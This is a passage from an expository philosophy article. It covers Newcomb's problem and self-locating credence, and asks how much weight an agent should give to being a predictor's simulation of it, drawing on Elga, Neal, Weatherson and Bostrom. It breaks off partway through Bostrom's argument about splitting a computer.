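# Fractional and redundant copies: how much weight an agent should give to being a predictor's model of it

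## Newcomb's problem and the chance of being the predictor's model

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and Nozick (1969) first published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, which asks readers to imagine a being whose predictions of their choices they trust almost completely. In the usual version, an agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). The predictor has already predicted the agent's choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected one-boxing. The contents of both boxes are fixed by the time the agent chooses.

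Some replies to Newcomb's problem start from the predictor's method. To predict a hard choice very accurately, the predictor may have to run a model of the agent detailed enough to have the same thoughts. If so, the agent cannot tell from the inside whether it is the original, who will get the money, or the model. This uncertainty can change what the agent should do, and the size of the effect depends on how much weight the agent gives to being the model. Any real model would probably be only approximate, and it might run on hardware that sometimes fails, or be run several times in case one run fails. Philosophers have no agreed rule for how much weight an agent should give to being such a model.

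### What the two theories advise

Evidential decision theory (EDT) rates an act by the result the agent should expect on learning that it had performed the act. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) calculates these expected values for Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is right with probability R, for one-boxers and two-boxers alike, one-boxing has an expected value of R × $1,000,000 and two-boxing has an expected value of $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. When R is 0.9, these values are $900,000 and $101,000. One-boxing has the higher expected value whenever R exceeds 0.5005, which is only slightly better than chance.

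Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act only by what it causes. The predictor has already filled the boxes, so the agent's choice cannot change what they hold. Whatever is in the opaque box, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only that one, so an agent following CDT takes both at any value of R. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal, 2006) recounts Nozick's addition of a friend who can see into the boxes. The friend would certainly advise taking both, and an agent who knows this might as well follow the advice.

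Philosophers remain divided on Newcomb's problem. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 31.19% of the 1,071 philosophers who answered accepted or leaned towards one box and 39.03% towards two. Decision theorists favour two boxes more strongly. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a breakdown of the same poll, reports that 21% of the 48 decision theorists favoured one box and 73% two. So most people who work on the problem find the causal reasoning sound, and an argument for one-boxing that starts from CDT ought to interest them more than another defence of EDT would.

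### Self-locating credence and Sleeping Beauty

That argument needs self-locating beliefs, which ordinary probability problems leave out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* defines them as beliefs about one's own position in the world, as opposed to how the world is in itself. For example, a hiker with a perfect map may still not know where she is on it. An agent's self-locating credence is how confident it is about where it is, what time it is, or which of several beings it is.

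The standard test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga introduced to the literature in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday either way. If the coin lands Tails, they then use a drug to erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. Each waking feels the same to her. How confident should she be, when she wakes, that the coin landed Heads?

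Halfers say Beauty's credence in Heads should be 1/2. David Lewis gave the best-known argument, that Beauty knew on Sunday she would wake at least once whatever happened, so waking teaches her nothing about the coin. Thirders, including Elga, answer 1/3, because over many repetitions only a third of all wakings follow Heads. Neal supports this answer with a bet, offered at every waking, that pays Beauty $2 on Tails and costs her $3 on Heads. With a credence of 1/2, she would expect to lose an average of 50 cents per bet, and with a credence of 1/3, she would expect to gain 33 cents. If she always accepts, she wins $4 on Tails and loses $3 on Heads, so she profits over time. A halfer can reply that the profit comes from betting twice when the coin lands Tails, and doesn't show what she should believe.

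In cases that involve copies of a person, thirding favours possible worlds that contain more copies and halfing does not. Both rules have awkward results. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, adapts a pair of puzzles from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An experimenter tosses a coin over a sleeping patient. On Heads she makes a thousand copies and wakes each in an identical white room, and on Tails she wakes the patient alone. Someone who thirds wakes up nearly certain of Heads, at odds of a thousand to one. Someone who halves stays at the more sensible-sounding even odds. In the second puzzle, the experimenter paints 999 of the thousand rooms blue. A halfer who wakes in a white room must then be about 99.9% sure of Tails, since on Heads a blue room was far more likely. Neal describes a larger-scale problem for thirding, in which a "presumptuous philosopher" prefers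 a theory with ten trillion intelligent species to an equally plausible one with ten, at odds of a trillion to one, and keeps that preference despite almost any experimental evidence.

The dispute continues. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfing. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) argues for thirding using an outsider, Prince Probability, whose credence in Heads starts at 1/2 and drops to 1/3 only when he enters a laboratory and meets Beauty awake. According to *Sleeping Kelly* (2025), some observers think the question has no determinate answer. The simplest predictor case does not depend on this dispute. If the predictor certainly runs one exact model of one original, there is a single possible world with two places where the agent might be, and both rules split the credence evenly between them. The rules differ once the number of copies depends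 on chance.

### A causal reason to take one box

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson put the argument in a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. He notes that an agent could base its choice on any private quirk. In his example, a man facing the boxes recalls a summer camp, a counsellor and a candy bar, counts 27 letters in their names, and takes one box because 27 is odd. A predictor that foresees this must have access to the man's memories and counting habits as well as his final act. Aaronson calls such prediction "you-complete", meaning that whoever can do it can predict everything else about the person too. The predictor is then running a copy of the agent, and the agent cannot tell whether it is the original or the copy. Pinching itself would not help, because the copy would do the same. If the agent is the copy, its choice affects the opaque box by ordinary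 causation, since the predictor looks at the choice and then fills the box.

Neal reached the same idea independently, and reports that the journal *Mind* had rejected a paper on it about twenty years before 2006. It is a little odd that the idea came so late because, as Neal points out, Lewis had remarked in 1979 that the best way to predict a person would be to build a replica and put it in a replica of the predicament. Lewis did not add that the person might then be the replica. The idea also weakens the support that Nozick's friend gives to taking both boxes. If the agent is the model, the friend may not be there at all, and a friend who understood the situation would advise taking one box.

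Commenters on the post objected to the first premise, that good prediction takes a full copy. One suggested that the predictor need only forecast the choice of box, for which a model of a small part of the brain might be enough. Another doubted that people, with their limited computation, can base a choice on just any feature of their past. Aaronson replied that the model must cover whatever the choice might be sensitive to, conceding that for some people this could be rather little. Neal limits the premise further by arguing that a predictor can do moderately well by sorting people into categories, for instance by education or blood pressure, and looking up what each category tends to do. This method doesn't simulate anyone's thoughts, so the agent can't be the predictor's model, and Neal advises taking both boxes. Only an accuracy of something like 0.9999 seems to require simulating the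 person's thoughts. Quantum physics rules out a perfect simulation, because no process can duplicate an unknown quantum state. Whether a coarser simulation could match a person's choices well enough is an open empirical question, and Neal expects that for some people it would often go wrong.

The argument also assumes functionalism, the view that a mind depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of. In the 2020 survey, 33.04% of the 1,020 philosophers who answered on consciousness accepted or leaned towards functionalism, more than chose any rival view. Someone who thinks a simulation would behave like a person but feel nothing can reject the argument, because an agent that knows it feels something would then know that it is not the model. By contrast, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, suggest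 that an agent should perhaps identify even with a prediction that involves no literal simulation. If identity depends only on behaviour or function, anything certain to act exactly as the agent does has some claim to count as a copy. This suggestion causes much of the difficulty with fractional weights, because it means that predictors containing nothing like a complete mind could count as copies.

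Suppose all of this goes through and the agent gives each possibility a credence of one half. If it is the original, one-boxing loses $1,000, whatever the model did earlier. If it is the model, one-boxing adds $1,000,000 to what the original will collect, whatever the original goes on to do. The causal advantage of one-boxing is therefore

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

Cooper and colleagues and Neal both arrive at this figure. Two-boxing no longer wins in every possible state of the world, so the usual CDT argument for it fails, although CDT itself is unchanged. EDT gives one-boxing an advantage of $999,000 × R in the same case, nearly twice the CDT figure when R is close to one. Neal attributes the gap to the number of choosers, because CDT counts only the effect of one choice, while EDT also treats that choice as evidence that the other chooser will do the same.

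One might object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, because an agent who may be the model is not sure that the boxes have already been filled. Neal accepts that the rules can be read as requiring this certainty, but holds that no Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect predictor is then possible.

### Why the model should care about the money

The sum above counts the original receiving a million dollars as a good result for the model. This needs some defence, since the model will never spend the money and the predictor will presumably switch it off soon after it chooses. Aaronson simply assumes that the model cares about the original's earnings. In a reply beneath the 2005 post, Aaronson says a simulated agent's goal is still to maximise the real one's earnings. The 2013 essay describes the two as "tethered together" and sharing common interests.

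The argument fails if the agent would not care about the original's money were it the model. Neal says such an agent should choose as though it were the original, because its choice affects something it values only if it is the original. It then takes both boxes under CDT, as it would without the argument, and one box under EDT, because one-boxing is evidence that the opaque box contains the money.

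Neal finds such indifference bizarre and doubts that it is coherent, because it would require a concern for "me" separate from any concern for people who closely resemble me. He argues that who a person is changes from minute to minute, so the same attitude would leave people indifferent to their own futures. That does not seem to follow, since people may care about tomorrow's self because it will grow out of today's and inherit its memories and plans. The original does not grow out of the model in that way. The two are more like branches from a common stem, and a selfish agent could care only about its own branch without contradicting itself. Neal's 2006 paper has a safer version of the argument, in which the agent had always meant to give the money to a worthy charity. The original and the model then want the same thing to happen, and neither needs to care about the other. The simulation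 argument is secure for agents with such aims, but for selfish agents it depends on an unsettled question about what selfishness covers.

### How much weight is enough

Nothing so far requires the two credences to be equal. Give the original a weight of 1 and the model a weight of w. Scaled to add up to one, they become a credence of w/(1 + w) in being the model and 1/(1 + w) in being the original. Write K for the sure sum in the transparent box and M for the prize. The causal advantage of one-boxing is then

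(w × M − K) / (1 + w),

which is positive exactly when w is greater than K/M. At the usual stakes K/M is 0.001. The table compares them with a version in which the transparent box holds $500,000 and the threshold rises to 0.5.

| Weight of the model (w) | Credence in being the model | Advantage of one-boxing, sure sum $1,000 | Advantage of one-boxing, sure sum $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | $499,500 | $250,000 |
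| 0.6 | 0.375 | $374,375 | $62,500 |
| 0.4 | 0.286 | $285,000 | −$71,429 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | $8,911 | −$485,149 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0005 | −$500 | −$499,250 |

With $1,000 in the transparent box, the exact fraction hardly ever matters. One philosopher might give a crude model half the weight of a person and another a hundredth, but both would take only the opaque box. The choice changes only if the weight falls below a thousandth. With $500,000 in the transparent box, a disagreement between 0.4 and 0.6 is enough to change the choice. Neal notes that authors often cut the ratio of the prize to the sure sum from 1,000 to 100 or 10, which raises the threshold for w to 0.01 or 0.1.

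The formula assumes that the model's choice settles the prediction and that the model values the original's money as much as the original does. Suppose instead that one-boxing by the model raises the chance of the prize by only d, and that the model values each of the original's dollars at a fraction c of its worth to the original. One-boxing is then better when w × c × d exceeds K/M. If w, c and d are each 0.1, their product is 0.001, which equals K/M at the usual stakes, so one-boxing has no advantage. An agent should therefore avoid counting the same defect twice, for example by lowering both w and d because the model is unreliable.

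### Four senses of counting in part, and three tests

Authors who give a model a fractional weight may mean any of four things. The first is the probability that the copy exists. If a coin toss decides whether the predictor runs an exact simulation or guesses, Cooper and colleagues find that the agent's credence in being simulated is 1/3 by thirding and 1/4 by halfing, though any simulation that does run is complete. The second is resemblance of content, since a model may share only some of the agent's memories and reasoning. The third is quantity of implementation, which is how much matter carries the computation or how many times the machine carries it out. This can vary while the content stays the same. The fourth is dependence, the degree to which the probability of each prediction varies with the agent's policy (the probabilities with which it takes each act). Cooper and colleagues express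 this with a "dependence function", which can be written down even for a predictor that contains nothing like a mind. A good argument for a fractional weight in one of these senses may not support it in the others.

A proposed weight must also be stable enough to act on, which it is if it passes all three of the following tests.

A slight change to a predictor's model should only slightly change an agent's credence that it is the model. Neal, in a footnote about artificial agents, asks whether two identical runs of a program in identical surroundings make one conscious being or two. If they make one, would a barely visible difference in some colours, with a tiny chance of different behaviour, make them two? If a predictor runs its model twice, a rule that counts identical runs once and differing runs separately raises the agent's credence in being a model from 1/2 to 2/3 once the colours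 differ, even though nobody might notice the difference.

*A new description of the same case.* An agent's credence that it is the predictor's model should not depend on which of two equivalent descriptions of the predictor it uses. Cooper and colleagues remark that any prediction that can be described as the result of some number of simulations can also be described as the result of one more, with the extra one ignored. Thirding over the longer description raises the credence from 1/2 to 2/3, although nothing in the world is different. An agent in the ignored simulation affects nothing, so the advantage of one-boxing falls from $499,500 to $333,000, but one-boxing is still the better choice in this example.

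*Added redundancy.* In this case the hardware changes but the prediction does not. Neal imagines a computer that performs every operation in duplicate to correct its own errors, and asks whether it produces two conscious beings and whether the answer matters for anything. It can matter to an agent whose weights depend on the amount of hardware. If the agent gives the model a weight of 0.3 and the transparent box holds $500,000, it takes both boxes. If an engineer then adds a duplicate circuit that never alters an output, and the weight doubles to 0.6, the same agent takes only one. Someone who believes that more hardware means more experience may accept that result and reject the test, but the agent would then need to know how the predictor's computer is wired before it could choose.

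## Weight by resemblance to the agent

An exact simulation matches the agent in every respect the agent could use to tell the two apart. A rougher model might leave out most of the agent's childhood, show the boxes in less detail, or reason by shortcuts. An obvious proposal is to weight such a model in proportion to its resemblance to the agent, but this can mean several things. Here s is a model's resemblance to the agent, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (an exact match), and w is its weight, as before.

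- *Threshold rule.* The weight w is 1 if s reaches some cut-off t, and 0 if it does not.
- *Discount rule.* The weight w is f(s), where f rises smoothly from 0 at s = 0 to 1 at s = 1. In the simplest case f(s) = s, and a model that is 60% like the agent has a weight of 0.6.
- *Shared-evidence rule.* Pick a level of detail at which to describe the agent's evidence, meaning its present experiences and apparent memories. Every model whose evidence fits that description has a weight of 1 and every other model has a weight of 0, however like or unlike the agent it is in other ways.

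Only the discount rule produces fractional weights. Philosophers who write about duplicates mostly argue over versions of the shared-evidence rule, so the case for fractional weights has to start with that debate.

### Equal credence for indistinguishable copies

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), Elga imagines a villain on a moon base who is about to destroy the Earth when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force. The Force has built a replica of the base and put in it a duplicate of him whose experiences are just like his. It will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should be exactly as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr. Evil, and so should surrender.

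The argument uses a principle Elga calls Indifference, which holds that similar centred worlds deserve equal credence. A centred world is a possible world with one individual and one time marked as "me, now". Two centred worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the marked individuals could not tell their situations apart by experience or apparent memory. Without the same-world condition, people would have to be as confident that they are brains in vats in some merely possible world as that they are where they seem to be. An exact simulation in the predictor's computer meets both conditions, so Indifference gives it a weight of 1.

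To support the principle, Elga describes researchers who duplicate a man called Al in his sleep and toss a coin with a 10% chance of Heads. On Heads they wake only Al, and on Tails only the duplicate. Elga holds that whoever wakes should still give Heads a credence of 10%, having learned nothing relevant to the toss. Let a be the credence in being Al that a sleeper would have if the researchers woke both. On waking alone, his credence in Heads should then be

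0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)),

which equals 0.1 only when a is 1/2.

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, give a general version of this formula and object that the argument is circular, because only someone who already accepts equal credence will agree that the sleeper learned nothing about the coin. If a is 0.9, for example, waking is enough to raise the credence in Heads to 50%, and nothing inconsistent follows. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo still regard equal credence as a reasonable default when there is no reason to favour either possibility.

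Weatherson's *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005) objects to assigning a precise probability at all. A roulette player has good reason to give each slot the same definite probability, but nobody has such a reason for a particular price of copper in twenty years' time. Weatherson treats "Am I Al?" like the question about copper, and argues that when Al wakes, the coin's outcome becomes uncertain in the same way. Similarly, suppose Jane knows nothing about horses but knows that Mack bets on whichever horse matches his die roll. When she hears Mack celebrating, she learns that the die landed 2 if and only if horse 2 won, so she can no longer rely on her probability of one in six for the die. Al could treat being Al and not being Al alike by giving each the same range of credences, say from 0.2 to 0.8.

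Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, goes further, arguing that no division of credence between identical copies in one world is rationally compelling. No physical process placed "me" in one body or the other, so there is no objective chance for the credence to match.

Given these objections, a weight of 1 for an exact model seems a sensible default, but it can't be proved, and someone who gives it 0.3 has made no logical mistake. The objections don't support the discount rule, though, because they apply even to perfect duplicates and so give no reason for the weight to depend on resemblance.

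### Differences that the agent can and cannot notice

A stricter use of evidence creates a problem for the discount rule. Neal (2006) recommends "full non-indexical conditioning", which means updating on the fact that *someone* in the world has all of one's memories and experiences, including details as minor as one's opinion of rice pudding. One does not also update on the fact that this someone is "me". Neal's aim is to compare theories about what the world contains. The method does not divide credence between two beings with exactly the same evidence, so something like Indifference is needed for that.

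Together, the two ideas create a dilemma for the discount rule. If the predictor's model sees only in shades of grey, an agent who knows this and sees a red box has evidence that the model lacks, so it is not the model, and the right weight is 0. If the model differs only in rounding some numbers to fewer decimal places, with no effect on what it experiences or remembers, the agent cannot tell whether it is the model, so Indifference gives the model a weight of 1. Neither case yields a weight of 0.6. Elga and Neal do not apply their principles to crude models; the dilemma extends their work.

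An agent who notices a difference between two copies can rule out being one of them only if she knows which copy has which feature. Adlam describes an experimenter who replaces a person with two copies and dyes one copy's hair blue and the other's green. One of the dyes stings. A copy who wakes with sore eyes has noticed a difference between the two, but if she does not know which dye stings, she still does not know the colour of her hair. Neal makes a similar point about Sleeping Beauty. Her two wakings are never quite alike, since a fly on the wall may crawl up on Monday and down on Tuesday, but she cannot work out the day from seeing it crawl up.

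An agent that knows only how likely the model is to have the feature can give the model a fractional weight. Suppose the original will certainly hear a ventilation fan, and the predictor's software includes the fan in one run out of ten. The predictor makes a single run, and the agent hears the fan, so there is a 10% chance that a model with the agent's evidence exists. Thirding gives the model a weight of 0.1 and a credence of 1/11, and one-boxing has a causal advantage of $90,000 at the usual stakes. Halfing gives a credence of 1/20 and an advantage of $49,050.

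These figures are a new illustration, but they have the same structure as the coin toss that Cooper and colleagues use to represent a predictor with 75% accuracy. The fraction is the probability that a full copy exists, not how closely a model resembles the agent. A model that matches the agent in everything but the fan has a weight of 0 once the agent hears the fan.

### Imperfect access to one's own evidence

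The dilemma also assumes that agents know exactly what their evidence is, and Weatherson gives an example in which they do not. Dr. Evil makes 999 duplicates of a student named Dakota and puts the thousand Dakotas in coloured cells numbered from 0 to 999. Cell 0 is green, cell 250 blue, cell 500 red and cell 750 yellow, and nobody can tell any cell from the next. Indifference seems to require each Dakota to give equal credence to being in any two neighbouring cells. A Dakota looking at a bright green wall would then have to think she is as likely to be in the red cell as in the green one, which is absurd.

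Weatherson suggests that Elga could deny, as the philosopher Delia Graff Fara does, that neighbouring colours are ever truly indistinguishable. Alternatively, Elga could count two situations as similar only if they are indistinguishable from all the same situations. Cells 0 and 1 then don't count as similar, because some cell further round will be just distinguishable from one and not from the other. With this change, Indifference no longer applies to Dakota, and she needs another way to divide her credence.

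One natural way to set her credences is to weight each cell by how probable her visual impression would be there. If cell 20 would produce this impression half as often as cell 0, it gets half the credence. Her credence then falls smoothly as the colour moves away from what she seems to see, which is the result the discount rule was meant to give. Weatherson does not take this step, but it seems the most favourable case for a graded weight, because an experimenter could test its measure of difference. The same method would cover a predictor's model whose box is a shade too blue, but not a model that reasons by a short cut the agent cannot detect, since the agent's impressions are equally probable with or without the short cut.

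Access may also be imperfect in the case of memory. Elga rejects an "intermediate view", which he credits to Jim Pryor, that learning about the duplication only partly undermines Al's memory of being Al. Someone who held this view might wake with a credence of 0.6 in being Al, which gives the duplicate a weight of about 0.67. In the version where only Al or the duplicate wakes, his credence in Heads would rise from 10% to about 14%. The duplicate's weight is fractional because of trust in memory, even though the duplicate is perfect.

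Some philosophers hold that a person's evidence is what that person knows. If so, the original's evidence may include the fact that it has hands, which rules out being a program, even though the program would feel just as sure that it had hands. Weatherson notes that such philosophers will reject Indifference from the start. He adds that Al may not know whether their theory is true, which is another reason for Al's credence to be a range.

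### Models that may have no evidence

It may be unclear whether a very crude model has any experiences or memories to compare with the agent's. If the agent is sure that the model feels nothing, it can give the model a weight of 0, as before. Bostrom's argument for fractional numbers of minds addresses a different case, a model whose parts fail at random.

An agent may not know whether a given model is conscious. If the agent has 30% credence that the model is conscious and shares the agent's evidence, thirding gives the model a weight of 0.3. As with the ventilation fan, this is the probability that a copy exists. But there may be no fact about whether the model has evidence, because "has evidence" may be vague, as "is bald" is. Counting a borderline model as half a copy would require a rule for turning vagueness into a number, and being borderline bald does not by itself give a man a 50%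 chance of being bald.

Weatherson proposes ranges for uncertainty about identity, and an agent could use one here as a more cautious option. If the weight may be anything from 0 to 1, one-boxing has a causal advantage somewhere between −$1,000 and $499,500, and the agent needs a further rule to choose. If the range starts at 0.01, every weight in it favours one-boxing at the usual stakes. With $500,000 in the transparent box, some weights from 0.01 to 1 favour one-boxing and others favour two-boxing.

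### Unequal weights as a hypothesis

A related problem arises in cosmology. In a large enough universe, everything humanity has recorded may recur elsewhere, and a complete theory of the universe does not determine which occurrence is ours. In *Science in a Very Large Universe*, Srednicki and Hartle (2009) add to the theory a "xerographic distribution", an assumption that assigns each copy of these records a probability of being ours. They treat this distribution as a hypothesis that scientists can test together with the physical theory, using Bayes' rule.

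The weights need not be equal. *The Xerographic Distribution* (Srednicki and Hartle, 2010) considers a theory that predicts one ordinary observer and a great many "Boltzmann brains", which are chance fluctuations with the same apparent memories. Under equal weights, the theory implies that our future will almost certainly look nothing like our past. A few seconds of ordinary experience refute that combination of theory and weights, but they are consistent with the same theory if the fluctuations get zero weight. *Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology* (Azhar, 2015) finds that when both the theory and the weights may vary, the assumption that we are typical does not always make our observations most probable.

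This is hard to apply to Newcomb's problem, although it seems to allow fractional weights. Srednicki and Hartle's copies all share the same data, so the distribution excludes any model with poorer evidence. Their continuum between Boltzmann brains and ordinary observers measures how accurately a copy's records reflect the outside world, not how closely one copy resembles another. An exact simulation of the agent might score badly on that measure, since it remembers walking into a room it never entered.

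Their reason for excluding Boltzmann brains also doesn't apply to the predictor's model. A scientist who believed she was a fluctuation would have no grounds for trusting the physics that led her to the idea. The predictor's model, by contrast, has accurate memories of what happened to the original, and believing that it is a model does not undermine its reasons for thinking there is a predictor.

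Unequal weights are also hard to test. The agent must choose before it has any evidence favouring one set of weights over another. Afterwards, the original finds that it has real money, which supports the weights that favoured the original. But by then the predictor has probably switched off the model, the only observer who could have recorded the opposite result. So an agent can adopt unequal weights as a hypothesis, but it will have to act on its prior opinion of them.

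### Faithful models and accurate predictions

Neal's 2026 paper gives a reason not to infer resemblance from accuracy, for example by treating a predictor with 70% accuracy as having a model that is 70% like the agent. A simulation might be so faithful that the agent could not tell whether it was the original or the simulation, yet the predictor's accuracy could be only 0.7 because a careless assistant sometimes fills the boxes wrongly. Conversely, a predictor that only sorts people into categories reaches an accuracy of 0.8 in one of Neal's examples.

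Even a simulation that closely resembles the agent may choose differently because, as Neal notes, a decision may depend on the exact strength or timing of a reaction. Neal still assigns a credence of one half to being the simulation, regardless of its accuracy, assuming it is good enough that the agent cannot tell from the inside whether it is the simulation.

The table applies the earlier formula for the advantage of one-boxing to three predictors, with $1,000 in the transparent box. The kinds of predictor come from Neal, but the comparison is new.

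| How the predictor works | Accuracy | Weight of the model | Causal advantage of one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up categories of people | 0.8 | 0 | −$1,000 |
| Simulates the agent faithfully, but the assistant misfills the box 30% of the time | 0.7 | 1 | $199,500 |
| Fills the box as the simulation chooses, but the simulation and the original choose differently 30% of the time | 0.7 | 1, if the agent cannot tell them apart | $499,500 |

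The assistant's errors reduce the effect of the model's choice but give no reason to reduce the weight. One-boxing by the model now raises the chance of the prize by only 0.4, from 0.3 to 0.7. In the last row, the model's choice still determines what goes in the box, so the advantage keeps its full value as long as the weight does. Full weight is easier to doubt here, because a simulation that so often chooses differently from the agent may also have noticeably different thoughts. Rules that base the weight on behaviour rather than the model's content need a separate defence.

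### Whether the weights are stable

Redundant hardware is not a problem for any of the three rules, as long as resemblance depends on thoughts and experiences rather than wiring. A duplicate circuit that never changes an output does not change the resemblance, so the weight stays the same.

The threshold rule is too sensitive to slight changes in the model. With a cut-off of 0.9, an improvement in resemblance from 0.899 to 0.9 raises the agent's credence that it is the model from 0 to 1/2, and the advantage of one-boxing jumps from −$1,000 to $499,500. Uncertainty about the cut-off would smooth the jump. If the agent thinks every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, thirding turns the threshold rule into the simplest discount rule, w = s. But such uncertainty makes sense only if there is a true cut-off, and no discovery about brains or computers seems likely to reveal one.

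Under the shared-evidence rule, a model's weight can also jump, depending on the level of detail the agent chooses for describing the evidence. Srednicki and Hartle fix a level suited to everyday physical description, which is reasonable for cosmology. For a predictor's model, the choice can change the weight from 1 to 0. A rough simulation has a weight of 1 if "a red box on a table" is enough detail, but 0 if the description includes the grain of the wood. Conditioning on all the evidence removes the choice in principle, but it excludes almost any model known to reproduce the agent's experiences or memories imperfectly.

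A smooth discount avoids jumps only once someone has specified how to measure the difference between the model and the agent, and none of Elga, Weatherson, Neal and Adlam offers a general measure. Without one, two accurate descriptions of the same model can give it different weights. A model that reproduces 95% of the steps in the agent's deliberation but only 10% of the agent's memories gets a weight of 0.95 if the measure is steps and 0.1 if it is memories. With $500,000 in the transparent box, a weight of 0.95 favours taking one box and a weight of 0.1 favours taking both. Memories are also hard to count, since a summer at camp could be one memory or a thousand.

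The shape of the discount also matters. At a resemblance of 0.5, the rule w = s gives a weight of 0.5, while w = s¹⁰ gives slightly less than 0.001. Both rules are smooth and give an exact copy full weight, but they lead to different choices even at the usual stakes.

Small weights also add up. Elga was uneasy that Dr. Evil could protect himself by filling his base with brains in vats, all in his own state of mind and facing torture if they surrendered. Indifference would then make him confident that he was one of them. The Defense Force could respond with more brains of its own, starting a "brain race". Under the discount rule, even crude models would be enough. A thousand of them with a weight of 0.01 each have a total weight of 10, so an agent would be 91% confident of being one of them, although none of them has the agent's perceptions or memories.

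## Bostrom's argument for fractional numbers of minds

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that a computer whose parts sometimes fail can produce a fraction of a mind, with an experience that is complete in every detail but amounts to less than one whole unit. If he is right, a model running on such parts could have a fractional weight even if it perfectly reproduces the agent's memories and thoughts.

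### One experience or two

Bostrom starts with two brains that are identical down to their atoms and in the same conscious state. *Duplication* is the thesis that they have two experiences that feel exactly alike. *Unification* is the thesis that they share a single experience. Neither thesis settles how many people there are, since one person might have two experiences at once, or two people might share one.

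Bostrom argues that the choice between Duplication and Unification has ethical consequences and so is more than a matter of words. Suppose someone is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. Under Duplication, the copy would add a second severe pain, which is a strong reason not to make it, whereas under Unification it would add none. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that torture could become less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's brain state already exists somewhere. The problem is worse if the universe is infinite, because chance would then almost certainly produce every possible human brain state. Under Unification, nobody could then add any pain or pleasure to the world.

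*Replication Ethics* (2017) describes a way to resist the ethical argument. Someone can accept that each computer emulation of a woman called Alice has its own experiences and still hold that running her life a second time adds no value. On this view, we can't infer the number of experiences from ethical judgments. The view has some appeal when Alice's life is happy, but it is much harder to accept when the second run repeats torture.

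Bostrom next argues that Unification would prevent observations from counting as evidence in an infinite universe. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at about 2.7 K (degrees above absolute zero). In an infinite universe, a few deceived observers would read 3.1 K even if the true value were 2.7 K. Under Duplication, far more experiences of reading 2.7 K occur than of reading 3.1 K, which helps to explain why a reading of 2.7 K is evidence for that value. Under Unification, each possible experience occurs exactly once, however many brains have it, so readings of 3.1 K would be as common as readings of 2.7 K and neither would be evidence of the true temperature.

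A supporter of Unification can answer by counting brains. Tappenden (2017), in *Objective Probability and the Mind-Body Relation*, defends a form of Unification and applies it to a version of the Dr. Evil case with two duplicates on Earth. On this view, Dr. Evil is one mind with three bodies. When he opens the door of his base, he will split into a mind with one body that sees the moon and a mind with two bodies that sees the Earth. Tappenden argues that Dr. Evil should treat these proportions of bodies as if they were objective probabilities, and so have a credence of 2/3 that he will see the Earth. Elga's principle of Indifference gives the same answer for three separate minds. By the same method, astronomers could learn from their readings because most of the brains involved see a reading of 2.7 K.

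Counting brains works less well when the copies are only approximate. *Everettian theory as pure wave mechanics plus a no-collapse probability postulate* (2019) describes three matching people who look at a dark, a medium and a light grey sample. They could tell dark from light, but couldn't tell medium from either. Under Unification, their one mind splits into a mind that sees dark and a mind that sees light, and the brain facing the medium sample belongs to both. The paper treats this as odd but not paradoxical. But each mind has two of the three brains, so Tappenden's proportions would give each a credence of 2/3, and the two credences would add up to more than one.

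Bostrom also appeals to intuition. He suggests that, under Unification, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that no brain has been in before, and stop at 10:34, when it enters a state that some distant brain has already been in. This counts against a version of Unification in which only the first brain to enter a state produces the experience, but it does not seem to count against Tappenden's version, in which every matching brain has an equal share in the one mind.

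Bostrom found only one explicit defender of Unification, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving identical inputs. A surgeon swaps a small part of one for the matching part of the other, and repeats this until all the matter has changed ends. If you are one of these brains, you don't cross the table at any step, yet you finish on the other side. Zuboff infers that you were on both sides all along, and ultimately that all conscious life contains only one person. Bostrom replies that the case may be a puzzle about persons, but there is one experience at each end of the table throughout, whether we say that the brains changed places or that they exchanged their matter. Duplication is therefore consistent with the swap, but so is Unification, since its supporters can describe every stage as involving a single experience.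 More recently, *A Set-Theoretic Metaphysics for Wavefunction* (2023) adopted Unification under the name "Unitary Mind".

None of these works discusses Newcomb's problem, but Unification would change it considerably. An exact model and the original would share one mind, so the question of which one the agent is would not arise. A single choice would both fill the opaque box and take it, which seems to give one-boxing a causal advantage of $999,000, twice the $499,500 that follows from a credence of one half. Bostrom's argument for fractions mostly assumes Duplication, as does the rest of this section.

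### Splitting a computer lengthwise

If copying a brain doubles the experience, the second experience should begin at some point during the copying. To find that point, Bostrom assumes a weak form of computationalism, according to which a powerful enough computer running the right program would have experiences. The program simulates both a mind and its surroundings, so two runs that start in the same state go through the same states. Bostrom then turns one such computer into two. The procedure for a single copper wire has four steps.

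1. Current flows along the wire as the program runs.
2. We imagine a plane along the length of the wire, which no current happens to cross.
3. An engineer slides a thin sheet of insulation into the wire where the plane was.
4. The engineer cuts through the insulation and moves the two halves far apart.

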